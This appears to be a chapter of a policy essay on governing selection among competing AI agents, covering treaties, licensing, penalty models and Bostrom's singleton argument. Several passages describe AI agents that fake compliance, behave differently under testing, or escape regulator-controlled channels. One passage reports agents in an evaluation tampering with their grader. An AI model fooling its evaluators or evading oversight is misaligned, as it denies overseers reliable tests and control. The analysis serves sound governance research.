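The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs before the end of the century. As the evidence of damage grew, the members agreed that these countries would stop almost entirely by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help pay for the change.

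Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. Production of CFCs has almost ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs as an example of states coordinating successfully with no authority above them.

It helped that chemical companies were close to having substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and stood to make money from the replacements. The treaty also banned its members from buying CFCs from countries outside it and, later, from selling to them. A country that refused to join would therefore have lost trade instead of taking customers from members.

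Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, imports and exports each year, and international inspectors don't visit their factories. But CFCs end up in the air, where any country can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

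As with the cruisers, businesses switched to chemicals the treaty did not restrict. Some of these substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well.

### Why one of the three lasted

The quality of the checks alone does not explain these outcomes. The naval powers could see one another's battleships, but their treaty still ended. The ozone treaty has survived even though it has relied on self-reporting and air samples and the CFC-11 cheating took about six years to expose.

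The larger difference was in what countries stood to gain. Substitutes for CFCs left little reason to cheat, and the trade rules made staying out expensive. Japan, by contrast, expected to gain a great deal from a larger fleet, and the treaty imposed no penalty for leaving. The gain from cheating on biological weapons was uncertain, but the Soviet Union could expect no penalty because nobody could prove what it was doing, so verification would have mattered most in that case.

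Three treaties are too few to establish a rule, and the ozone case is an optimistic guide to AI because CFCs were not weapons, whereas governments value AI for military as well as commercial reasons. The largest AI data centres, like battleships, are few and hard to hide. Research on algorithms is more like biology, where a small team can do a great deal and the same work can serve permitted and prohibited ends. The closest substitute for a more capable model is the model people already have, and they would settle for it only if they did not expect a rival to get a better one.

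### The most detailed draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a full treaty with commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that has long warned about superintelligence. Their treaty would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

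AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms, so the draft restricts both. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The H100s in the second-to-last row are Nvidia AI chips. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and only listed methods are allowed |
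| Training run above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

A cluster of sixteen H100s would be small enough to escape monitoring, but it would be a poor way to break the main cap of 10²⁴ operations. It would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The cap is strict enough to rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released early in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1 itself.

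A cap on computation would limit AI capability less and less as training became more efficient. The draft uses an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, as well as research into better AI chips and ways of training across scattered sites.

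The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Under a pact binding only the two countries, the next developer might reach the same point in a couple of years. The draft is therefore meant for nearly every country to join, and members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. These trade measures resemble those of the Montreal Protocol and might work well while a handful of companies make most of the advanced chips.

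Members that found someone breaking the rules could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. The other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own soil.

### Checking the chips

Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate those with about 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to find the smaller clusters through sales records, interviews and informants.

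The treaty lets people use the chips to run existing models but not to train large new ones, so inspectors must check how the chips are used as well as find them. They could measure a site's power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of its declared work to see whether the results match. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Slow cables could therefore keep a cluster from training while leaving it useful for other work.

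Monitoring built into the chips would make inspections less intrusive. A 2024 estimate was that designs able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. By late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought two to five years was still about right. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to stay on site or verify that the machines were off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, but cameras can't show what a chip is computing.

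The checks on research depend more on people. By a rough count, the leading AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, few enough that governments could interview many of them and place auditors in the riskiest organizations. The draft also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Pasechnik's defection shows that one insider can reveal a great deal, but it may be years before one comes forward.

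The draft repeats a weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors go to a suspected site at short notice, needs the consent of both council members, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, as the Soviet Union could have blocked action in the Security Council. The draft borrows the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. Under the draft, each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and could treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

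The draft is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if existing models could automate AI development, a treaty would also have to control how people used them, which would require much more invasive checks. If Amodei is right that AI now helps to build its successors, a treaty signed today would need those checks from the start.

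### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese statement the next day still called it AI.

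China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete. He was speaking on 10 November, before a meeting of the two countries' leaders in Shenzhen. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

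The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. In Fearon's terms, the dialogue may reduce private information a little. An alert could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and shared testing methods might make claims about a model easier to judge. Neither country has given up anything that it would need the other to match, so the commitment problem hasn't yet come up.

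On 23 November the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. But the United States and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, can each veto its decisions, so the United Nations could not impose limits on either of them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and proposed building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel fits that first stage. However, the naval powers began scrapping battleships about a year after the invitations to negotiate went out, so states can move quickly when their leaders want the same thing.

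### Whether a training cap would reach agents already in use

If the MIRI draft came into force, the company that sells grocery agents could no longer train a larger model. It could still run a hundred agents on its current model, give each a different prompt, and every month copy the ones that saved customers the most money. Pilgrim and colleagues did much the same in simulated markets without training a model, so even a training cap of zero would not have stopped them.

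The draft treaty counts a process as training only if it changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies can change an agent's prompts, memories and tools without changing its parameters, and all three can affect how consistently the agent pursues a goal. The treaty's technical body would watch for prompting methods that made old models much more capable, and could tighten other rules in response. But it would be looking for dangerous capabilities, and an agent can come to pursue a goal more consistently without becoming more capable.

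Companies could also keep retraining their agents on a small scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore learn from about 17 billion tokens before reaching 10²² operations, the point at which training would require permission. Reinforcement learning would reach that limit with less training data, because the model must also generate the attempts it learns from. But the limits apply to each run separately, so a company could train many variants under the limit and keep whichever did best.

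The cap would not change the covariance between coherence and fitness in the Price equation, so maximizers would take over in no more rounds than before.

The cap might strengthen the selection that remained. When the Washington treaty limited battleships, navies spent more effort on cruisers. Similarly, AI companies that could not compete through larger models would have more reason to compete through prompts, tools and small retraining runs, which are much quicker than building a new model. The draft would also let its council limit chip production. If the supply of chips were fixed, a company that wanted to run more copies of one agent would eventually have to switch off copies of a different one.

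A cap could still weaken the effects of selection, because selection can spread only the kinds of agent that exist. If strongly coherent agents can come only from very large training runs, a cap would keep them from appearing, and competition among the weaker agents would matter much less. The cap would also limit the abilities of any maximizer that did take over. But nobody knows whether coherence depends on scale in this way, and shard theory gives some reason to doubt it.

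A treaty on selection itself would have to govern which agents companies and armies keep and copy. That would be much harder to verify. A satellite can detect a data centre, and an inspector can measure its network traffic, but neither observation would show why a company retired one agent and made a million copies of another. Lineage records like those Rana and Singh propose would help, if the parties trusted one another's. Armies would probably be the last to open theirs, and the MIRI draft already allows less physical access at sensitive sites. Each government would have to write the rules for commercial agents into its own law and enforce them in its own market.

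## Licensing and regulation of a market that stays competitive

A licensing law would require a company to get a regulator's permission before selling an AI agent. Companies with permission would still compete for customers, so selection would continue. The law would change the fitness function, the rule linking an agent's traits to how much it spreads. An agent would have to pass the regulator's tests as well as please its users.

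Suppose again that maximizers leave 105 copies for every 100 left by the same number of shard-like agents. If the regulator blocks 5% of the copies of each kind, the ratio doesn't change, and maximizers take over as quickly as before. If it blocks 10% of the maximizers' copies and 2% of the shard-like agents' copies, maximizers leave 94.5 copies for every 98 left by shard-like agents, and the maximizers' share falls from 90% to 10% in about 120 rounds. But agents that are good at reaching goals may also be good at passing tests. If the regulator blocked a larger share of shard-like agents than of maximizers, licensing would make maximizers spread faster.

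### Minimum standards for aircraft and drugs

Most licensing sets a minimum standard and leaves the products above it to compete. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. Boeing and Airbus then compete on price, range and fuel consumption. Flying has become very safe under this system, although the two companies have competed fiercely for decades.

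The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can undermine a standard. Boeing developed it in a hurry after Airbus began winning orders with a more efficient version of its A320. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. The FAA left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The pilots' manual contained almost nothing about new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

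Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective, but usually not that it is better than the medicines already on sale. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in this process, in both the United States and Europe. If each new AI agent took that long, the 90 rounds in which maximizers took over in the earlier example would last more than 600 years. But only selection by customers would slow down that much, because a company could test thousands of versions in its own laboratory while it waited and submit the one that did best.

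Drug regulators can also rely on an approved pill staying the same, but an agent's behaviour can change whenever its maker rewrites its prompt or the agent stores a new memory. A regulator would have to either approve every change, which would be slow, or let untested variants compete.

### A fishery that drew lots

A regulator could also license the competitors and then stop them from competing with each other. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes fishers in Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, who did this for themselves. By the early 1970s, the roughly 100 fishers there were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets, and the competition had raised their costs.

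Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a better system. Every September, the licensed fishers listed the usable sites, spaced so that no net blocked the fish heading for the next one, and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day until May, because the fish reversed their migration. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site was sure to arrive early, so anyone who took it out of turn would meet the rightful user. The fishers settled the few violations at the coffeehouse.

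Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, works out when fishers will keep to such a lottery without outside enforcement. Suppose a good site yields 14 a season and a poor one 6, and two boats at the same site split its yield. A fisher who drew the poor site for the whole season would do better to move to the good one and get 7 instead of 6. Under daily rotation, both fishers average 10 a season, so they have much less to resent. In a larger fishery, a fisher who stayed at the best site would also wrong a different neighbour every day.

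The lottery seems to have ended an expensive contest. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), a case record from Arizona State University, counts 45 small boats in the late 1970s, 37 in 1983 and 40 in 1985, and credits the fishers' rules with limiting the fleet. Its contributors could find no information on what has happened to the system since.

A regulator might license ten grocery agents, assign each household one of them by lot, and rotate the agents every month. No agent would then gain households by being more relentless. Some selection could remain, though. In Alanya, as Kaivanto points out, a fisher with more skill, better-kept gear or greater effort still caught more. Similarly, if companies earned a share of the money their agents saved, a more relentless agent would earn its company more from the same households. A flat fee would prevent this, but it would also remove much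 of the company's incentive to make the agent good.

Customers, unlike fish, also care who serves them. A household with a bad agent would have to keep it until the end of the month or find an unlicensed one. The company whose turn it was would notice the lost business, as a fisher would notice a boat in the wrong place, but the household would side with the company breaking the rules. The fishers were also a small group who knew one another, whereas anyone can run a model whose weights are public.

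### Penalties on copying

Short of taking an agent off the market, a regulator could restrict how much it spreads. Lo and Zhao model such a penalty in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They consider four types of agent:

- Self-directed agents put everything into their own spread and take the penalty when the regulator identifies them.
- Compliant agents really do behave as the regulator wants, which costs them a fraction c of their copies.
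- Display agents stay self-directed but give up a fraction c_D of their copies to look compliant.
- Escape agents give up a fraction c_E to spread outside the channels the regulator controls.

An agent that the regulator judges to be self-directed loses a fraction π of its copies. The regulator misjudges both self-directed and compliant agents with probability ε. For each copy that an agent with no penalties or other losses would leave, a self-directed agent therefore leaves 1 − (1 − ε)π on average and a compliant agent leaves (1 − c)(1 − επ). Display and escape agents avoid the penalty, so a display agent leaves 1 − c_D and an escape agent leaves 1 − c_E.

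Compliance has to pay better than risking the penalty, which gives a lower limit:

π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

There is also an upper limit, because the regulator penalizes some compliant agents by mistake. As the penalty grows, these mistakes cost compliant agents more, while display and escape agents still lose nothing to it. Compliance beats both of them only if

π < (k − c) / (ε(1 − c))

where k is the smaller of c_D and c_E. In the paper's example, compliance costs 0.10, display 0.15 and escape 0.20, and the error rate is 0.10. The lower limit is then 0.10/0.81, or about 0.12, and the upper limit is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. At three different penalties, the types leave these shares of the copies they could have left without any costs or penalties:

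| Type of agent | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91% | 73% | 19% |
| Compliant | 89% | 87% | 82% |
| Display | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Escape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Spreads most | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

A regulator that saw misbehaviour at a penalty of 0.3 and tripled the penalty would end up with agents that only looked compliant. Better tests would be more useful than a higher penalty. If the error rate doubled to 0.20, the range of useful penalties would shrink to between 0.16 and 0.28, and with an error rate above about 0.27 no penalty would favour compliance. If the burden of display were 0.19 instead of 0.15, any penalty above 0.12 would favour compliance, unless it stopped an agent's copying altogether.

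These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how much display would disadvantage a real agent. The assumption that display always works is pessimistic, and the upper limit would rise if occasional closer inspections exposed some display agents.

The model also assumes that the regulator applies the penalty in every round. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers agents in an environment that sometimes rewards finishing the task and sometimes rewards good conduct. Suppose the environment rewards conduct in one round out of ten, and copies of an agent that make the wrong choice for that round leave no successors. If every copy puts the task first, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if a tenth of its copies behave well. Rare but severe inspections might therefore produce agents that break the rules most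 of the time.

### Models of regulated races

Most game-theoretic models of AI regulation are about developers. Selection in these models acts on how companies behave, because companies copy whichever strategy earns more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an early model in which two developers need W steps to win a prize B. A safe developer takes one step a round, while an unsafe one takes s steps but has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

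When the prize B is much larger than every other payoff, two safe developers each expect half of it after W rounds, or B/(2W) a round. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner, and each expects s(1 − p)B/(2W) a round. Both are therefore better off safe when p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize, so it expects s(1 − p)B/W a round and its rival gets nothing. If a developer is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival, safety has the higher expected payoff only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

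If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. When the chance of disaster is above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe but race anyway, so regulation helps them. Below 33%, Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm, because developers gain more from speed than they lose in disasters. That conclusion is based only on the developers' gains and losses. People outside the race might well want regulation if the chance of disaster were 30%.

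More recent evidence suggests that developers may respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people play a similar game in pairs. Unsafe moves were faster but added to a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more cautious when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. By one estimate, a player's odds of making an unsafe move nearly doubled right after the rival made one, and players who were behind tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these last two comparisons, which therefore need repeating. If companies behave the same way, a larger fine may change less than a rule that binds every competitor.

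In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same game and adopted more extreme policies than people did. That could matter if companies let AI agents make such decisions.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race for ever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. A licence that required companies to disclose what their models could do might therefore help them slow down, even if it set no limit.

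It also matters which company needs the licence. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist, such as a grocery firm, that adapts it. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Each company then maximises its profit by adding half a unit, so the product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

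Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.9. The general-purpose company can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway. Safety falls from 1 to 0.9, the general-purpose company's profit rises to 0.9, and the specialist's drops to 0.09. If the regulator instead requires 0.55 from the general-purpose company and 1.1 from the finished product, safety rises to 1.1 and each company earns about 0.80. Both are better off than without regulation, because neither can leave the work to the other. Licensing only finished agents could therefore lead the laboratories that supply their models to spend less on safety.

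*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) identifies fines for accidents and subsidies for safety work as ways to raise safety investment in a similar market. But its analysis assumes a properly designed audit, and the penalty model shows that outcomes depend heavily on the audit's design.

Customers who knew which products were safe might also do some of the regulator's work by choosing them. In the simulations of *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), press coverage can push developers toward safety, unless it is unreliable or safety is too expensive. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) imagines a village with two genies, one that leaves villagers feeling satisfied and another that audits each wish for harm to the village. Once enough people use the auditing genie and talk about their experiences, it can win over the whole village permanently,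 even if its audit measures the wrong harms. A government that made one audit compulsory might also lock in an audit that measures the wrong harms.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) reports less encouraging results from language models playing regulators, developers and users. When users trusted developers only if regulators seemed effective, developers and regulators tended to behave worse than when users trusted developers fully. But language models may be poor stand-ins for companies, and real users can buy from a competitor instead.

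### Proposals in 2026

In his June essay, Amodei recommends regulating frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. A government agency or an authorized private organization would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Companies would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

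Amodei previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices, because the risks were still too unclear to test for. He warns that under a rigid list of requirements, companies can spend 95% of their effort on items that matter little, while some of the biggest dangers aren't on the list at all. A bad list would also misdirect selection, since companies would keep whichever models scored well on it.

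The four tests, like the training cap in the MIRI draft, would apply to models, so they could miss selection among agents that differ only in their prompts, memories or tools.

Rana and Singh's licensing scheme covers these. It would tie an agent's release to limits on how the agent can spread. The agent could not obtain cloud computers on its own or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would need a signature that its developer could revoke. The scheme would also require independent logs of risky actions and shutdown tests set in advance. In the penalty model, such measures would make escape harder. That would widen the range of useful penalties if escape were easier than display, but in the paper's example display is easier.

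Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but it has not become law. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If the government could enforce such a ban, the forbidden systems would have a fitness of zero. If companies could keep selling the permitted systems, those would still compete, and companies would probably build systems as close to the legal limit as they could, as the navies did with their 10,000-ton cruisers.

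Casar has also called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban would suspend more selection than one might expect from its scope, because it would stop systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which run rounds of selection internally.

### Who benefits from the tests

Sacks also criticized licensing as regulatory capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, quotes him warning that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, argues that a large company can afford independent testing and compliance with complicated rules, while a ten-person start-up can't. Miller compares this to letting the makers of brand-name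 drugs design an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. The exemptions would help a start-up that builds modest models or adapts someone else's, but not one that wanted to train a frontier model. The cost of computers would probably deter that start-up before the cost of testing did.

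If regulatory capture did drive out competitors, the remaining companies would have some of a monopolist's freedom to sell gentler agents. A greater danger to the agents' values is that a company might influence the tests. The tests are part of the fitness function, and a company whose agents were already relentless would have a strong reason to lobby for tests those agents could pass.

### Whether a regulator could test for coherence

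None of these proposals would have a regulator measure coherence. An examiner could try to do so with a money pump, offering the agent a series of trades to see whether it ever pays to get back to where it started. An agent that did so would have inconsistent preferences, but one that didn't might be either a maximizer or one of Thornley's agents with gaps in its preferences.

Thornley's example could help an examiner tell them apart. If the examiner added a dollar to the egg, only an agent with a gap might still choose the wedding album. The examiner would have to repeat this for a great many pairs of options. An agent might also be perfectly consistent about groceries but have many gaps in its preferences about other things.

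Relentlessness is easier to see in an agent's behavior. An examiner could fill the cupboards, leave money in the account, and check whether the grocery agent keeps shopping. The examiner could also tell the agent to stop halfway through an order, which is roughly how a shutdown test works.

Such tests measure conduct, and two agents can behave the same way for different reasons. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these differences can matter later, because agents that give identical answers may learn and generalize differently. The penalty model has the same limitation, since it defines alignment by behaviour and not by the agents' goals. Some of its compliant agents could be maximizers that complied only because it was the best policy at the time.

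Software, unlike an aircraft wing, can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but AI agents may learn to exploit tests without anyone intending it. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 agents were each given a hacking task. *Alignment by Socialization* cites an independent investigation which found that much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

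Regulators could run the equivalent of a road test by examining agents at work in real households and withdrawing the licences of those that wouldn't stop. This could catch relentless agents that had behaved well in the laboratory, but it would miss a maximizer that had not yet had anything to gain by breaking the rules. Competition would keep spreading that agent under a valid licence.

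## A single system or authority above all others

Each of the arrangements so far leaves somebody outside it, such as a foreign company, a state that cheats, or a hobbyist with a model whose weights are public. A singleton would leave nobody outside. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

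Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. The machine might be almost invisible, enforcing a few background rules while people ran their own lives. Even a moral code could qualify, if its followers favoured one another so reliably that everybody else found it worth joining. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

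Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because the largest human groups have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. Assadi describes a similar trend, but observes that no single state has ever ruled the whole world.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, first argues that evolution can't be trusted to make things better. Life on Earth has become more complex, and people have recently become much richer, but only creatures whose history went well are around to observe it. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would still see a long record of success. Even if past progress was nearly inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last.

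The next premise is that traits people value could become a handicap. Bostrom imagines a future economy of uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. Uploads hire specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. Those who insist on doing these things for themselves gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work.

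Humour, art and play may advertise health, wealth or intelligence, as a peacock's tail does, but Bostrom doubts that this would preserve them among advanced agents. Such agents may not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect them and certify their qualities using fewer resources than these displays require.

The agents Bostrom wants to protect somewhat resemble shard-like agents, although neither scenario is exactly about coherence. These agents value friendship, sport and food for their own sakes, and their rivals gain by dropping whatever doesn't help them spread. Bostrom does not claim that either scenario will happen, only that there is no strong reason to assume it won't.

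He also argues that selection could become much faster. Most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible; a man who did would donate to every sperm bank that would take him. People can forgo such chances to reproduce because human reproduction is slow, which has allowed the economy to grow faster than the population. Uploads or AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly and might double their numbers in days, so agents that wanted to multiply would soon outnumber those that didn't.

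If the default path is bad, Bostrom sees only two ways to avoid it. One is to prevent the unwanted agents from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but agents also change when they learn, acquire new abilities or combine with one another. Stopping these changes would require a static society. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would willingly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

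The other way is to change the fitness function. A government could tax the agents it wanted fewer of and subsidize the ones it wanted to keep. A tax that exactly cancelled the maximizers' 5% advantage in the earlier example would stop selection on coherence while leaving agents free to compete in other ways. But the tax authority would have to know which agents were maximizers, and a singleton would not necessarily have a better test for that than a licensing regulator.

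Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value the gentler agents could pay for them without any government. More productive agents might steal from the gentler ones or buy favourable laws. The gentler agents' values might change over time. And if a million people want such agents to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay.

The last step in the argument is that only a singleton could impose the tax. If one country protected its gentle agents and another maximized growth, selection would reappear at the level of countries. In an economy of uploads, the gap between them could grow very quickly. If two economies started at the same size and one doubled every four weeks while the other doubled every five, the first would be six times the size of the second after a year. The slower country might foresee this and drop its protections at once. A singleton could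 keep them because it would have no competitors.

### Coordination and defence as alternatives

Two of Assadi's three ways to avoid an evolutionary future don't require a single authority. Assadi and Bostrom disagree about strong coordination among states partly because they use words differently. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Assadi grants that the boundary is fuzzy, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789.

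A strong defensive advantage is an alternative to a single authority. Defenders have an advantage when territory or resources are easier to hold than to take. If the advantage is strong enough, a group can live however it likes without worrying that a more competitive neighbour will replace it.

Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. On the continents, farmers displaced hunter-gatherers over thousands of years. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over it. The most isolated Andamanese went on hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. This protection required no treaty or government, but it lasted only until navigation improved.

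Something similar might happen in space, where Assadi notes that the distances or physics may favour defenders. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. But Assadi doesn't claim to know which side future weapons will favour before then, and nobody else knows either.

A perfect defence would also protect gentle agents without suspending selection. If 1,000 of them lived behind an impregnable wall while 1,000 maximizers outside grew by 5% a round, the gentle agents would make up about 1.2% of the total after 90 rounds, even though none had died. Bostrom counts this as a second way of being outcompeted and still considers it a disaster, because the maximizers would take all the unclaimed resources. Someone who cared only about the survival of gentle agents could worry less.

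Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

For example, with invented probabilities of 60% that no world government forms, 70% that strong coordination is then missing too, and 50% that defence then doesn't help either, the lower bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might still allow competition. The bound also assumes that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI doesn't seize power first. A 10% chance that either assumption fails would lower it to about 19%.

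The calculation depends entirely on its inputs and on the assumption that only these three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. It is more useful for showing how confident an optimist has to be. To push the bound below 1% by changing only the first number, they would have to be more than 97% sure of a world government.

### A lead and the power to use it

A company or country with the best AI would be a singleton only if it could stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superior technology to do this. But a lead doesn't automatically give this power. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet it has far more than a twentieth of the political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. A coalition with 95% of the world's output might still have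 to bargain with one that had the other 5%.

The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. That made Britain a leading power but didn't let it rule the world. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take the United States or China from about 15% to 95%. The country's output would have to grow about 108-fold relative to everyone else's. This would take almost 50 years if the country gained 10% a year on the rest of the world, and less than seven if its relative size doubled every year. Other countries would have much more time to respond at the slower rate.

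A new weapon could matter more than either. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, Assadi thinks it might be able to conquer the world without a large change in relative wealth. A leader could also become more dangerous by caring less about its losses. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a state that could destroy its rival with a first strike but would lose 90% of its inhabitants to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for human beings, but for a state of copied minds that didn't object to deletion, it might be no worse than an ordinary day's turnover, because the state could soon build new hardware and run the copies again.

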